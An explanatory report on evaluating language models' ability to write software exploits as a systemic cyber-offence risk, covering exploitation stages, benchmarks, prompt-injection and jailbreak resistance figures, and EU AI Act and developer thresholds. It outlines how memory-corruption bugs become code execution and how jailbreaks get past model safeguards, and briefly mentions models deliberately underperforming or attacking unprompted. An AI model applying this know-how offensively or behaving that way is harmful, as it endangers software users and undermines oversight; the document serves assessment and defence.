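# Assessing Language Models' Ability to Exploit Software as a Systemic Cyber-Offence Risk

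## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the models that write them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its security rules forbid. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as read another customer's files or run commands on a company's server. Writing exploits has long been slow work for a small number of specialists. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) found a model that could write working exploits for V8, the heavily defended engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Regulators and AI developers treat this ability as a possible source of large-scale harm, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls the risk "cyber offence".

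Official definitions of a vulnerability cover more than flaws in code. The definition from NIST, the US standards agency, includes weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures and internal controls. CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduces NIST's wording. Tests of language models mostly concern code, although a badly configured network can be just as useful to an attacker.

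### One flaw, from bug to control

Suppose a company's web server runs an imaginary program called Larch, which makes thumbnails of photographs that customers upload. Each photograph file begins with a record of its size. Larch reserves that much memory, then copies in the whole picture, even if it is larger than the recorded size. Any excess overwrites whatever is next in memory. Larch's security rule allows customers only to send pictures and receive thumbnails. This bug lets them break that rule by altering other memory, so it is also a vulnerability.

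An attacker first has to get Larch to run the faulty lines, perhaps by sending the one picture format whose code contains the mistake. That gains nothing by itself. The next step is to send a file that sets off the spill and crashes the program. Such a file is a proof of concept, an input that shows a vulnerability can be reached or triggered but does not yet give an attacker anything useful. Thumbnails stop until somebody restarts Larch. That is a nuisance, and could be worse on a more important service, but the attacker has learnt no secrets and controls nothing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post by researchers at Claude's developer Anthropic, also distinguish triggering a vulnerability from gaining something useful through it. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts a deliberate crash among the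 things an exploit may achieve, so anyone reading a published success rate has to check what the testers accepted as success.

Turning the crash into an exploit takes more precision. The spilled data crashes Larch because it overwrites data the program needs. A careful attacker can make it overwrite one chosen item with a chosen value. If that item controls how much memory Larch copies into its next thumbnail, the returned picture will contain extra data from the server, possibly pieces of other customers' photographs or a password. The attacker now has an exploit primitive, a partial ability gained from a flaw, and can use it to build a full exploit.

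Some primitives work only inside one isolated part of a program's memory, while others can read or write anywhere in it. A running program keeps a record in memory of which instruction comes next, so an attacker who can write anywhere can overwrite that record and divert the program. This brings them close to the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which is the ability to run any chosen code inside the attacked program or system. With it, the attacker can do whatever Larch had permission to do, such as open or delete every stored photograph or connect to other machines on the company's network.

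Permissions still limit what an attacker gains. If Larch runs under a restricted account, taking over the whole server requires another vulnerability, often in the operating system. Browsers have similar limits. Cheng and colleagues compare arbitrary code execution in V8 to control of a single browser tab. Groß (2024) says in *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, a talk from Google's V8 security team, that an attacker with that control needs another Chrome flaw to run code without confinement.

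Lee and Brumley check for 16 separate abilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining primitives that work only inside V8's sandboxed memory, gaining general ones, and taking control. Of the nine models they tested, four rarely got beyond triggering the bug, and another four built confined primitives but almost never general ones. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study, uses the same tiers and separately reports the share of attempts that reach general primitives or better. Epoch AI relays an estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities in one large test collection permit arbitrary code execution, even with standard defences off. A model that gets no further than a crash may therefore lack the skill to continue, or the bug may not be exploitable any further.

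### Why a crash is much easier than an exploit

Exploiting a program is harder than crashing it because the attacker must make it fail in one exact way, and defenders have spent decades making that difficult.

As a common defence, the operating system places Larch's code and data at random addresses each time the program starts. An attacker who prepared a malicious picture on a private copy of Larch does not know where the crucial item sits in memory on the company's server, and a wrong guess usually causes another crash. The attacker therefore needs a primitive that reveals addresses before one that changes memory is much use. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 898 exploitation tasks, also describes stack canaries, which are secret values that a program stores beside the records of where it should resume work. A spill that overwrites such a record tends to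 overwrite the canary too, so the program can detect the damage.

A sandbox confines risky code so that damage inside it cannot spread. The developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, described their sandbox in a 2024 post. Before it was added, memory corruption among a web page's JavaScript objects could let attackers read and write the rest of the process. With the sandbox on, V8 no longer keeps ordinary memory addresses among those objects. It uses positions counted from the start of the sandbox, or references to entries in a protected table, so a corrupted value should not give access to memory outside the sandbox. An attacker then needs another vulnerability, in the sandbox itself. The team had good reason to build this protection, because every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in real use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that handles web pages,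 and 60 per cent of those flaws were in V8. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1 per cent or less.

A hardened target is a system with strong, up-to-date defences of this sort switched on. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who achieves arbitrary code execution in the current version of V8, even when the underlying flaw is already public, which suggests that much work remains after a flaw is discovered. Wang and colleagues tested models with standard defences off and on, and found that the defences substantially reduced the models' success but did not eliminate it.

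Exploits also differ in reliability. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt, so an exploit that works one time in ten is far less useful than one that works consistently. Lee and Brumley account for this in their grading by rearranging memory between rounds and crediting an ability only if it works in all three.

### Patches, N-days and zero-days

Larch's flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it. The company can rely only on general defences, because no specific remedy exists. Suppose a researcher reports the flaw and Larch's makers release a patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability, in March. The flaw is then an N-day, meaning a vulnerability that was disclosed N days ago.

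At about this point the flaw would normally receive a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue with one record for each disclosed vulnerability. Larch's flaw might be CVE-2026-12345. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the year is when the number was assigned or the flaw became public. It is not necessarily the year of discovery, and it doesn't show when a programmer made the mistake. Testers who want flaws that a model cannot have read about during training therefore need the actual disclosure date.

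Publishing a patch protects everyone who installs it, but also shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee and Brumley give models the patch along with each V8 flaw, so the models can find the faulty lines by reading it. If the company waits until June to install Larch's March patch, attackers have three months to exploit a flaw they didn't have to discover themselves. The company's risk during those months depends heavily on how long it takes to write an exploit. Epoch AI expects that if the strongest models were widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

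### Discovery, exploitation and the rest of an attack

Discovery is noticing that Larch copies too much data, and exploitation is turning that mistake into control of the program. An attack on an unknown flaw needs both, while an attack on an N-day can start from someone else's discovery. Defenders practise both skills too. Wang and colleagues note that a working exploit helps defenders judge how severe a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check that a defence works.

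Progress in finding vulnerabilities is weak evidence of progress in exploiting them, and vice versa. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public record on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a clear jump in exploitation but was unsure about discovery. Companies using the model had reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but the number found also depends on the size of the search, and these companies had received a great deal of money to look. Earlier models were also already good at finding vulnerabilities.

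Exploitation is only one part of an attack, which can be divided roughly into access, exploitation, movement through a network, and effect. Published schemes often use more stages. Access to Larch is easy because anyone may upload a picture, but an attacker could reach the same flaw in a program on an internal machine only after getting into the network. Once the exploit has worked, the attacker searches the server for stored passwords and for routes to other computers. Moving to the next machine may take a second exploit, or just a password found on the first. The effect is whatever the attacker wanted, such as stolen research, encrypted files or stopped machinery. Some attacks skip stages. A thief who wants only the photographs can take them straight from Larch's server, and someone who has bought an employee's password may need no exploit.

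The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes real attacks as chains of dozens of steps across many machines. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) includes a simulated corporate attack with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. A model that is strong at one stage may be weak at the next. The agents tested for *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) could exploit real flaws in web software but struggled with the long sequences that follow a break-in. *RangeFactory* (August 2026), which used 1,148 simulated networks, reported a substantial gap between early compromise and sustained movement through a network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, accordingly includes separate exercises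 for network attack, for vulnerability research and exploitation, and for evading detection.

### How a model works on such a task

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run Larch without a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a budget. The model writes a request, for example to run Larch on a particular picture. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model succeeds, ends the attempt or uses up its budget. Researchers usually call the model and harness together an agent.

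Lee and Brumley give every model in their main comparison the same six tools. One supplies the task description, one runs commands, three list, read and write files, and one submits an attempt for grading. Each attempt may last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of the model's reasoning and one use of a tool. Wang and colleagues instead set a two-hour wall-clock limit, which favours models that respond quickly.

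To exploit the Larch flaw, an agent might read the source code, write a malformed picture, run the program on it and examine the crash with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program's memory and instructions. It would then guess what the spill had damaged and try a slightly different picture. Human exploit developers work in much the same way, and most of their attempts fail too. In Lee and Brumley's tests, the complete V8 exploits typically took 110 to 200 turns. The harness can also affect how far an agent gets. Reminders to continue helped one model considerably but made another perform worse, so a score reflects both the model and its harness.

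Testers still need proof that the agent broke in, since a model's own report of success may be wrong. Many use a capture-the-flag exercise, a format that human security competitions made popular. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, where only an attacker who finds and exploits weaknesses should be able to read it. In Wang and colleagues' version, the flag shows that unauthorised code ran, and a second AI agent then reviews the record to check that the first one used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. Many capture-the-flag exercises involve small programs with planted flaws, and even AISI's hardest ones test particular skills in isolation. To test a longer attack, evaluators build a simulated computer network called a cyber range.

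Models have improved quickly on all of these exercises. Their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and 2025 was also the first year a model completed an expert-level task. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack. By then AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete from eight months to 4.7. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that the newest models had improved faster than even the 4.7-month estimate implied. On 1 December AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced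 a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both of those OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no human defenders.

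## Deciding what is being tested: the attacker's ability or the target's resistance

An "exploitation" result for a language model may mean that the model broke into other software, or that somebody found a way to break or mislead the model. An assessor has to decide which of these to measure before choosing a test. Offensive cyber capability is how much a model can do to attack computer systems when it is trying to and nothing restricts it. Robustness is how well a system, including an AI system, withstands attack or manipulation. A model can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, a model that writes reliable browser exploits might still follow instructions hidden in a web page and send its user's emails to an attacker.

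| | Offensive capability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | The model, as an attacker | A system, as a target: an AI model, a browser, a company's network |
| What stays fixed | Targets, tools and budget | The attacker, or a set of prepared attacks |
| What counts as success | The model gains a forbidden ability, such as running its own code | The target goes on obeying its security rules |
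| Who usually suffers | People who rely on the attacked software, many of whom have never used the model | The target's own users and owner |
| Who must act | The model's developer, by limiting misuse, and software makers, by patching | Whoever builds or runs the target |

A higher score can also mean more risk or less, depending on the test. A higher success rate against browsers means that a model could do more harm if misused, while a higher rate of refusing attackers means that it is harder to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model and the safeguards around it, includes both kinds of figure, and both are higher than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

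### Attackers in rows, targets in columns

Suppose two invented models, Wren and the newer Heron, each make 100 attempts to exploit Larch, the thumbnail program with the memory flaw. Larch's makers supply three builds: one with no defences, one with the standard defences of random addresses and stack canaries, and one that adds a sandbox around the code that reads pictures. The numbers are successful attempts.

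| | No defences | Standard defences | Standard defences and sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Heron | 90 | 50 | 10 |

Differences between rows measure the attacker's capability, because the target stays the same within a column. Heron beats Wren on every build. Only the target changes along a row, so differences between columns measure the target's robustness, and the sandboxed build is the hardest to break.

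CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports a test that compared attackers' ability against the same target. Anthropic set two of its models to work on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times in several hundred attempts, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice. Wang and colleagues tested the target's resistance by running the same models with defences off and then on.

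Changing the target between tests can make a comparison of scores misleading. Suppose the developer tested Wren in March on the build without defences and published a score of 60 per cent, then tested Heron in September on the sandboxed build and published 10 per cent. Anyone comparing the two scores would conclude that the newer model was much less dangerous, although Heron does better on every build. A change of target can also exaggerate an improvement. If the developer had used the standard build for Wren and the undefended one for Heron, the score would have risen by 70 points, from 20 to 90. The better model accounts for 30 of those points and the easier target for 40, but working that out would require testing one of the models on the other's build.

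Even in a fair comparison, the measured gap between two models depends on the target. Heron succeeds one and a half times as often as Wren when Larch has no defences, but five times as often against the sandbox. If every model beats a target, or none does, the results show no difference between the models. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's collection of V8 flaws, at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so the benchmark cannot show whether a later model is better.

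Robustness depends on the attacker in the same way. Larch's makers could truthfully advertise that their sandboxed program withstands 98 per cent of Wren's attempts. After Heron's release, the figure for the strongest attacker would be 90 per cent, even though nobody had changed Larch's code. A robustness figure therefore needs the attacker's name beside it, and probably a date.

### Sandbox Bench

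Sandbox Bench, one of the tests in the Astra system card, is structured like this grid. It consists of 22 capture-the-flag challenges on software of the kind OpenAI uses internally. Five of the targets are runtimes, which run code written in a particular language. Fourteen are parsers, which read files in a particular format, as Larch does. Three are egress proxies, which control which traffic can leave a network. The models received the source code, and all but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days.

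| Targets beaten | Runtimes (5) | Parsers (14) | Egress proxies (3) | All (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

Comparing the rows shows how the models differ in ability. Against the same targets, Astra beat ten and Sol beat one, and any judgement of how dangerous Astra could be should include that result. But OpenAI says it built the test to learn where hardening the first layer of defence would do the most good, and that requires comparing the columns, which show how well each target resisted. Astra beat four of the five runtimes but only five of the fourteen parsers, which suggests that engineers should start with the runtimes.

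The column reading is the less reliable of the two. One different outcome would change the runtime figure by 20 percentage points and the proxy figure by 33. The targets also contain different flaws, and those in the runtimes may have been easier to exploit. Hardening one runtime and attacking it again with the same model and budget would be a cleaner test of robustness. A captured flag also does not mean that Astra could have escaped from OpenAI's systems, where containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround the runtimes.

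### When the model is the target

A comparison of two models can measure their resistance to attack instead of their ability to attack. Tests of prompt injection and jailbreaking do this by running the same attacks against each model. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets past the model's refusal training. The people harmed may have nothing to do with the model.

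In OpenAI's own tests of injection through outside material, resistance rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with Astra. Failures fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra had already been trained against similar attacks.

Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, provides an outside check. Using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer, it estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol. The improvement is still large, but 8.5 per cent is much less reassuring than 0.21 per cent to someone who lets an agent read their post. The figures are compatible because 0.21 per cent is an average over single attacks, while 8.5 per cent allows for repeated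 attempts.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives Astra a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent on jailbreaks aimed at cyber misuse, against 59 per cent for Sol. The system card gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 88.4 to 94.4 and 53.9 to 64.1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of attacks is a better explanation for at least part of it. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to get past its earlier models, and it warns that those models' low scores are to be expected. Astra and Sol faced the same prompts, but the prompts had been chosen to work against Sol. Astra would presumably score lower on prompts developed against it. However, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learnt to recognise one attacker's style.

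The jailbreak figures also describe the model alone, without the filters that surround it in the public product. They are averages over single prompts, but a determined attacker will try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would get through at least once about 83 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice and ban the account. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI's separate tests with longer conversations count a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

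### The same division in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses much the same vocabulary for both matters, so the wording needs care. In the European Commission's text, *Recital 110* explains what the Act means by systemic risk. It includes offensive cyber capabilities and mentions "vulnerability discovery, exploitation". The Code of Practice bases its cyber offence category on this recital. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's rules for the most capable models, the category covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example through automated exploit generation. In both texts, the model helps somebody attack something else.

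Article 15(5) of the Act concerns AI systems as targets. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". High-risk systems include many that employers use to sort job applications. An applicant who hid an instruction in a CV to move it to the top of the pile would be attempting this kind of interference. The provider of the sorting system is responsible for meeting the requirement, and may have bought the underlying model from another company. That provider can learn almost nothing about compliance from a model's score for writing V8 exploits.

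Providers do not have to meet this duty yet. An amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed it. According to the European Parliament, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that form part of products under EU safety law. The change applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Article 15 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

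Article 55(1)(d) also concerns resistance, but it requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115* lists the dangers, including accidental leaks, theft of the model and circumvention of its safety measures. Under Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories protect their models against unauthorised release, access and theft. The required measures include regular software updates to reduce the risk of "vulnerability exploitation". This refers to exploitation that could happen to the developer, rather than exploitation that a model might help with, as in Recital 110.

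Commitment 6 also gives an example of a rule that fixes the attacker. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to withstand, including "non-state external threats". The Future of Life Institute's copy defines these as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. This definition is much more useful than a general promise of security, but it doesn't specify which AI models the team can use. The same ten people are a stronger attacker with Heron than with Wren. The Code partly allows for this by having signatories consider the current and expected capabilities of their own models when they set their security goal.

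A developer can have no duty under Commitment 6 and still face a cyber-offence risk. The commitment stops applying once the developer publishes a model's parameters (the learnt numbers that make up the model), because they can no longer be stolen. Anyone can then download the model and use whatever ability it has to exploit other people's software.

### How weak safeguards release a capability

A model's safeguards limit access to its offensive capabilities, so their robustness matters too. The Code's list of risk sources includes offensive cyber capabilities and a model's vulnerability to "adversarial removal of guardrails". Commitment 5 therefore requires safeguards, such as refusals, filters and staged access, to withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. Theft also matters because a thief can run a copy of the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

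Safeguards can hide much of a model's capability, as OpenAI's figures show. With ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, and Sol completed 5 per cent. Under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders, Astra completed 92 per cent and Sol 90 per cent. A tester who saw only the results under ordinary safeguards might have ranked Astra as the weaker exploit writer, but would have been measuring how often each model declined to help.

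An assessor therefore needs to measure the model's capability without safeguards and, separately, how much of that capability an attacker can reach with safeguards in place. OpenAI uses ExploitBench for both. With access through Daybreak Blue, the benchmark measures Astra's skill. With the safeguards on and a jailbreak applied, it tests whether the jailbreak yields working exploits or only fewer refusals. Some jailbreaks get past refusals but make the model worse at the task.

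Cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about produced no qualifying exploits, and four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and the company then added protections against them. Whether such results are good enough for release is a separate decision.

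Resistance to jailbreaks protects only against malicious users. OpenAI also prepares for the possibility that a model attacks something without being asked. No jailbreak is involved in that case, so protection has to come from the model's own behaviour, monitoring and containment.

### Skill at defence

A model that is good at breaking software may not be good at repairing it. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server that lets users read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs to find only one piece of code with this flaw, while a defender has to find and correct every piece that has it without disabling downloads, which are the server's purpose. Defence is also harder to grade, because a patch that blocks one exploit may not block a close variant.

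The benchmark has 250 tasks covering 185 of the weakness types catalogued in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The researchers put new vulnerabilities into real open-source projects. An agent receives the code and a description of the threats to that code, but no hint of what is wrong, where, or in how many places. It has an hour to write a patch, without internet access. An attempt scores 1 if the patch blocks the prepared exploits and the program's normal functions still pass their tests, and 0 otherwise. A patch that removes a feature along with its flaw therefore scores 0.

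Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first among eleven agents, passing 67.1 per cent of its attempts. Astra ranked fourth with 64.2 per cent, and the lowest score was 42.0 per cent. Astra was the most consistent, passing all four attempts on 138 tasks, but it gained little from retries. It solved 72.8 per cent of tasks at least once, compared with 79.2 per cent for Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6 per cent of its attempts at about four cents each, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. That price difference matters to anyone with a lot of old code to check.

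CWE-bench compares models on fixed tasks, so it is a capability test in form. The capability it tests makes software more robust, and in the Larch grid a good repair would lower the numbers for both Wren and Heron. Subtracting a model's defensive score from its offensive one would be a mistake, because a patch protects only those who install it. Safeguards can also affect the defensive score. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if a safety filter blocks the task, so a developer that tightens its filters against attackers may lower its model's defensive score without making the model worse at repairing code.

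## What the assessment must establish under the EU Code and developers' thresholds

Whether a developer may release a model depends on more than the model's score for exploit writing. For the most capable models on the EU market, the AI Act and its Code of Practice set out what else the developer must establish. The largest developers also have their own thresholds, and a model can cross one company's threshold but not another's.

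### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) of the Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on it and the people those companies serve.

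If thousands of companies run Larch and a new model lets any criminal with a subscription write an exploit for it, the risk could well be systemic. A single theft of photographs from a server running Larch would be a crime, but not a systemic risk.

The definition of systemic risk shifts as the most advanced models improve. Once every cheap model has a capability, the risk from it is arguably no longer specific to the most advanced models, even if it harms more people than before. The Code avoids part of this difficulty by naming four risks that signatories must always assess, including cyber offence.

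Recital 110 mentions the "operational use" of vulnerabilities as well as their discovery and exploitation. Appendix 1.4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, adds that a model can enable large-scale attacks by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. A model can therefore qualify by helping only experts or by making beginners competent. The appendix lists vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling as examples, so even an excellent exploit-writing score is evidence about only one of the four.

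### Who has to do the assessment

Article 51 determines which models count as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing power. This threshold determines who must do an assessment and has no bearing on its findings. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, many of them nowhere near the frontier.

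Article 55(1) places four duties on these developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its infrastructure. These duties are legally binding, and developers can choose to follow the Code to show compliance. CSET says signing the Code brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

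### The Code's procedure

Suppose the developer of Heron, the stronger of the two invented models in the Larch tests, has signed the Code. Measure 2.1 requires it to list the systemic risks that Heron might pose and to add the four that the Code specifies. Cyber offence is one of those four, so the developer must include it even if Heron performs poorly at hacking. Measure 2.2 then requires the developer to write scenarios describing how the harm might come about.

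The analysis begins with information that does not depend on Heron (Measure 3.1), such as records of past attacks, expert interviews, forecasts and the abilities of rival models. This information can change what is worth testing. For instance, if the attackers in a scenario nearly always get in with stolen passwords, writing exploits may matter less than moving through the network afterwards.

The developer next tests Heron (Measure 3.2), and the tests must include some open-ended work in case Heron can do something nobody thought to look for. The developer then models the paths from ability to harm (3.3) and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be (3.4). Under the Code, the estimate can be a range of probabilities set against a range of losses in euros, or a label such as "moderate", so two developers can both comply while publishing estimates that nobody could compare.

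The developer must keep monitoring Heron after release (3.5). Unless Heron is comparable to a model already accepted as safe, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If Heron contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must send an initial report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five days of learning of Heron's involvement. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

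Measure 4.1 covers how the developer uses the analysis to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add other metrics, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers are unsuitable, a developer may use other criteria, but only for risks outside the Code's list of four. Cyber offence is on that list, so it always needs tiers.

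The developer also has to apply a safety margin, and the Larch figures show why. Suppose its top tier begins when a model exploits the sandboxed build in 15 per cent of attempts. Heron managed 10 in 100, which looks safely below. But with only 100 attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 17 per cent, so chance alone could be hiding a model that belongs in the top tier. The Code lists further reasons for caution:

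- Heron may improve after the assessment, for example with better tools.
- The testers may have failed to draw out its best performance.
- Attackers may get round the safeguards that the developer is counting on.

If better harnesses raised earlier models' scores by half, the same gain would take Heron's score from 10 per cent to 15, and a cautious developer would treat Heron as having reached the threshold. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so a reader of the assessment should look for the developer's own figure and the reasoning behind it.

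Because one tier must remain unreached, a developer whose model enters the top tier has to define a new tier above it, at the moment when it knows least about what such a model could do. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision. A model that reaches a high risk tier can still be released if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The developer decides what risk is acceptable and must justify that decision in a Model Report to the AI Office.

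The report must explain what would make the justification fail, and how the risk differs between the model with safeguards in place and the fully elicited model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office normally gets the report by the day of release. If the model is among the developer's most capable and has changed, the Office also gets an update at least every six months. The public might get only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

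### What Appendix 3 demands of the tests

Appendix 3 requires the tests in a full assessment to have internal validity (the results are accurate for the test setting) and external validity (they are a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere), and to be reproducible by other people. The Code suggests using large samples, keeping test material out of the training data, and reading the records of individual attempts. For external validity, it suggests documenting how the test differs from the real world. Assessors who use an exploit test that gives the model a patch, as Lee and Brumley's does, should therefore state plainly that it does not test whether the model can find the vulnerability itself.

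The Code sets a useful minimum for elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's best performance. Testers must match the skill of the attackers they describe in their scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal group with a well-built harness, testing the model without one and with a ten-minute limit is not enough. Testers must also match the tools that ordinary users are expected to have, and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Where the case for release depends on safeguards, they must also test those safeguards under attack.

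The assessors need relevant expertise, and three years' work in the field is one sufficient sign of it under the Code. They also need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can spot a software bug or a refusal that has lowered the score. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. That is a long time for companies that release a new model every few months, so it's worth checking how long the testing took in any published assessment.

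Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies when the developer searches properly but finds nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Every successor meets this condition on a saturated benchmark, such as ExploitBench after GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, even if the successor is more capable. The developer must still rule out new scenarios and any known differences that would raise the risk.

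Appendix 3 names no benchmark, pass mark or attempt budget. Those choices stay with the developer and its evaluators.

### The thresholds developers set for themselves

Companies wrote thresholds before the Code existed. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and every policy in METR's original 2024 review used capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. The three policies discussed here differ a good deal on cyber.

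OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating both the search for "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities and their exploitation. A model that exploits vulnerabilities someone else found has therefore shown only half of what the second route requires.

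Critical also has two conditions, and a model need meet only one. The first is that a model with tools can, without human intervention, find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. The second is that a model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. The second condition does not require a zero-day, so a new way of combining stolen passwords and badly configured machines might be enough.

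OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model outside the company, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before it uses one on a large scale internally. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards and security would be. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and treats GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

OpenAI has a separate document for the Code and Californian law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has three cyber tiers. Tier 1 covers help equivalent to public resources, or material assistance with known methods of attack. Tier 2 follows High but adds that the model gives substantial uplift "to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats both conditions of Critical. Although the tiers are similar, the two documents define severe harm very differently. In the *Preparedness Framework* it means thousands of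 deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

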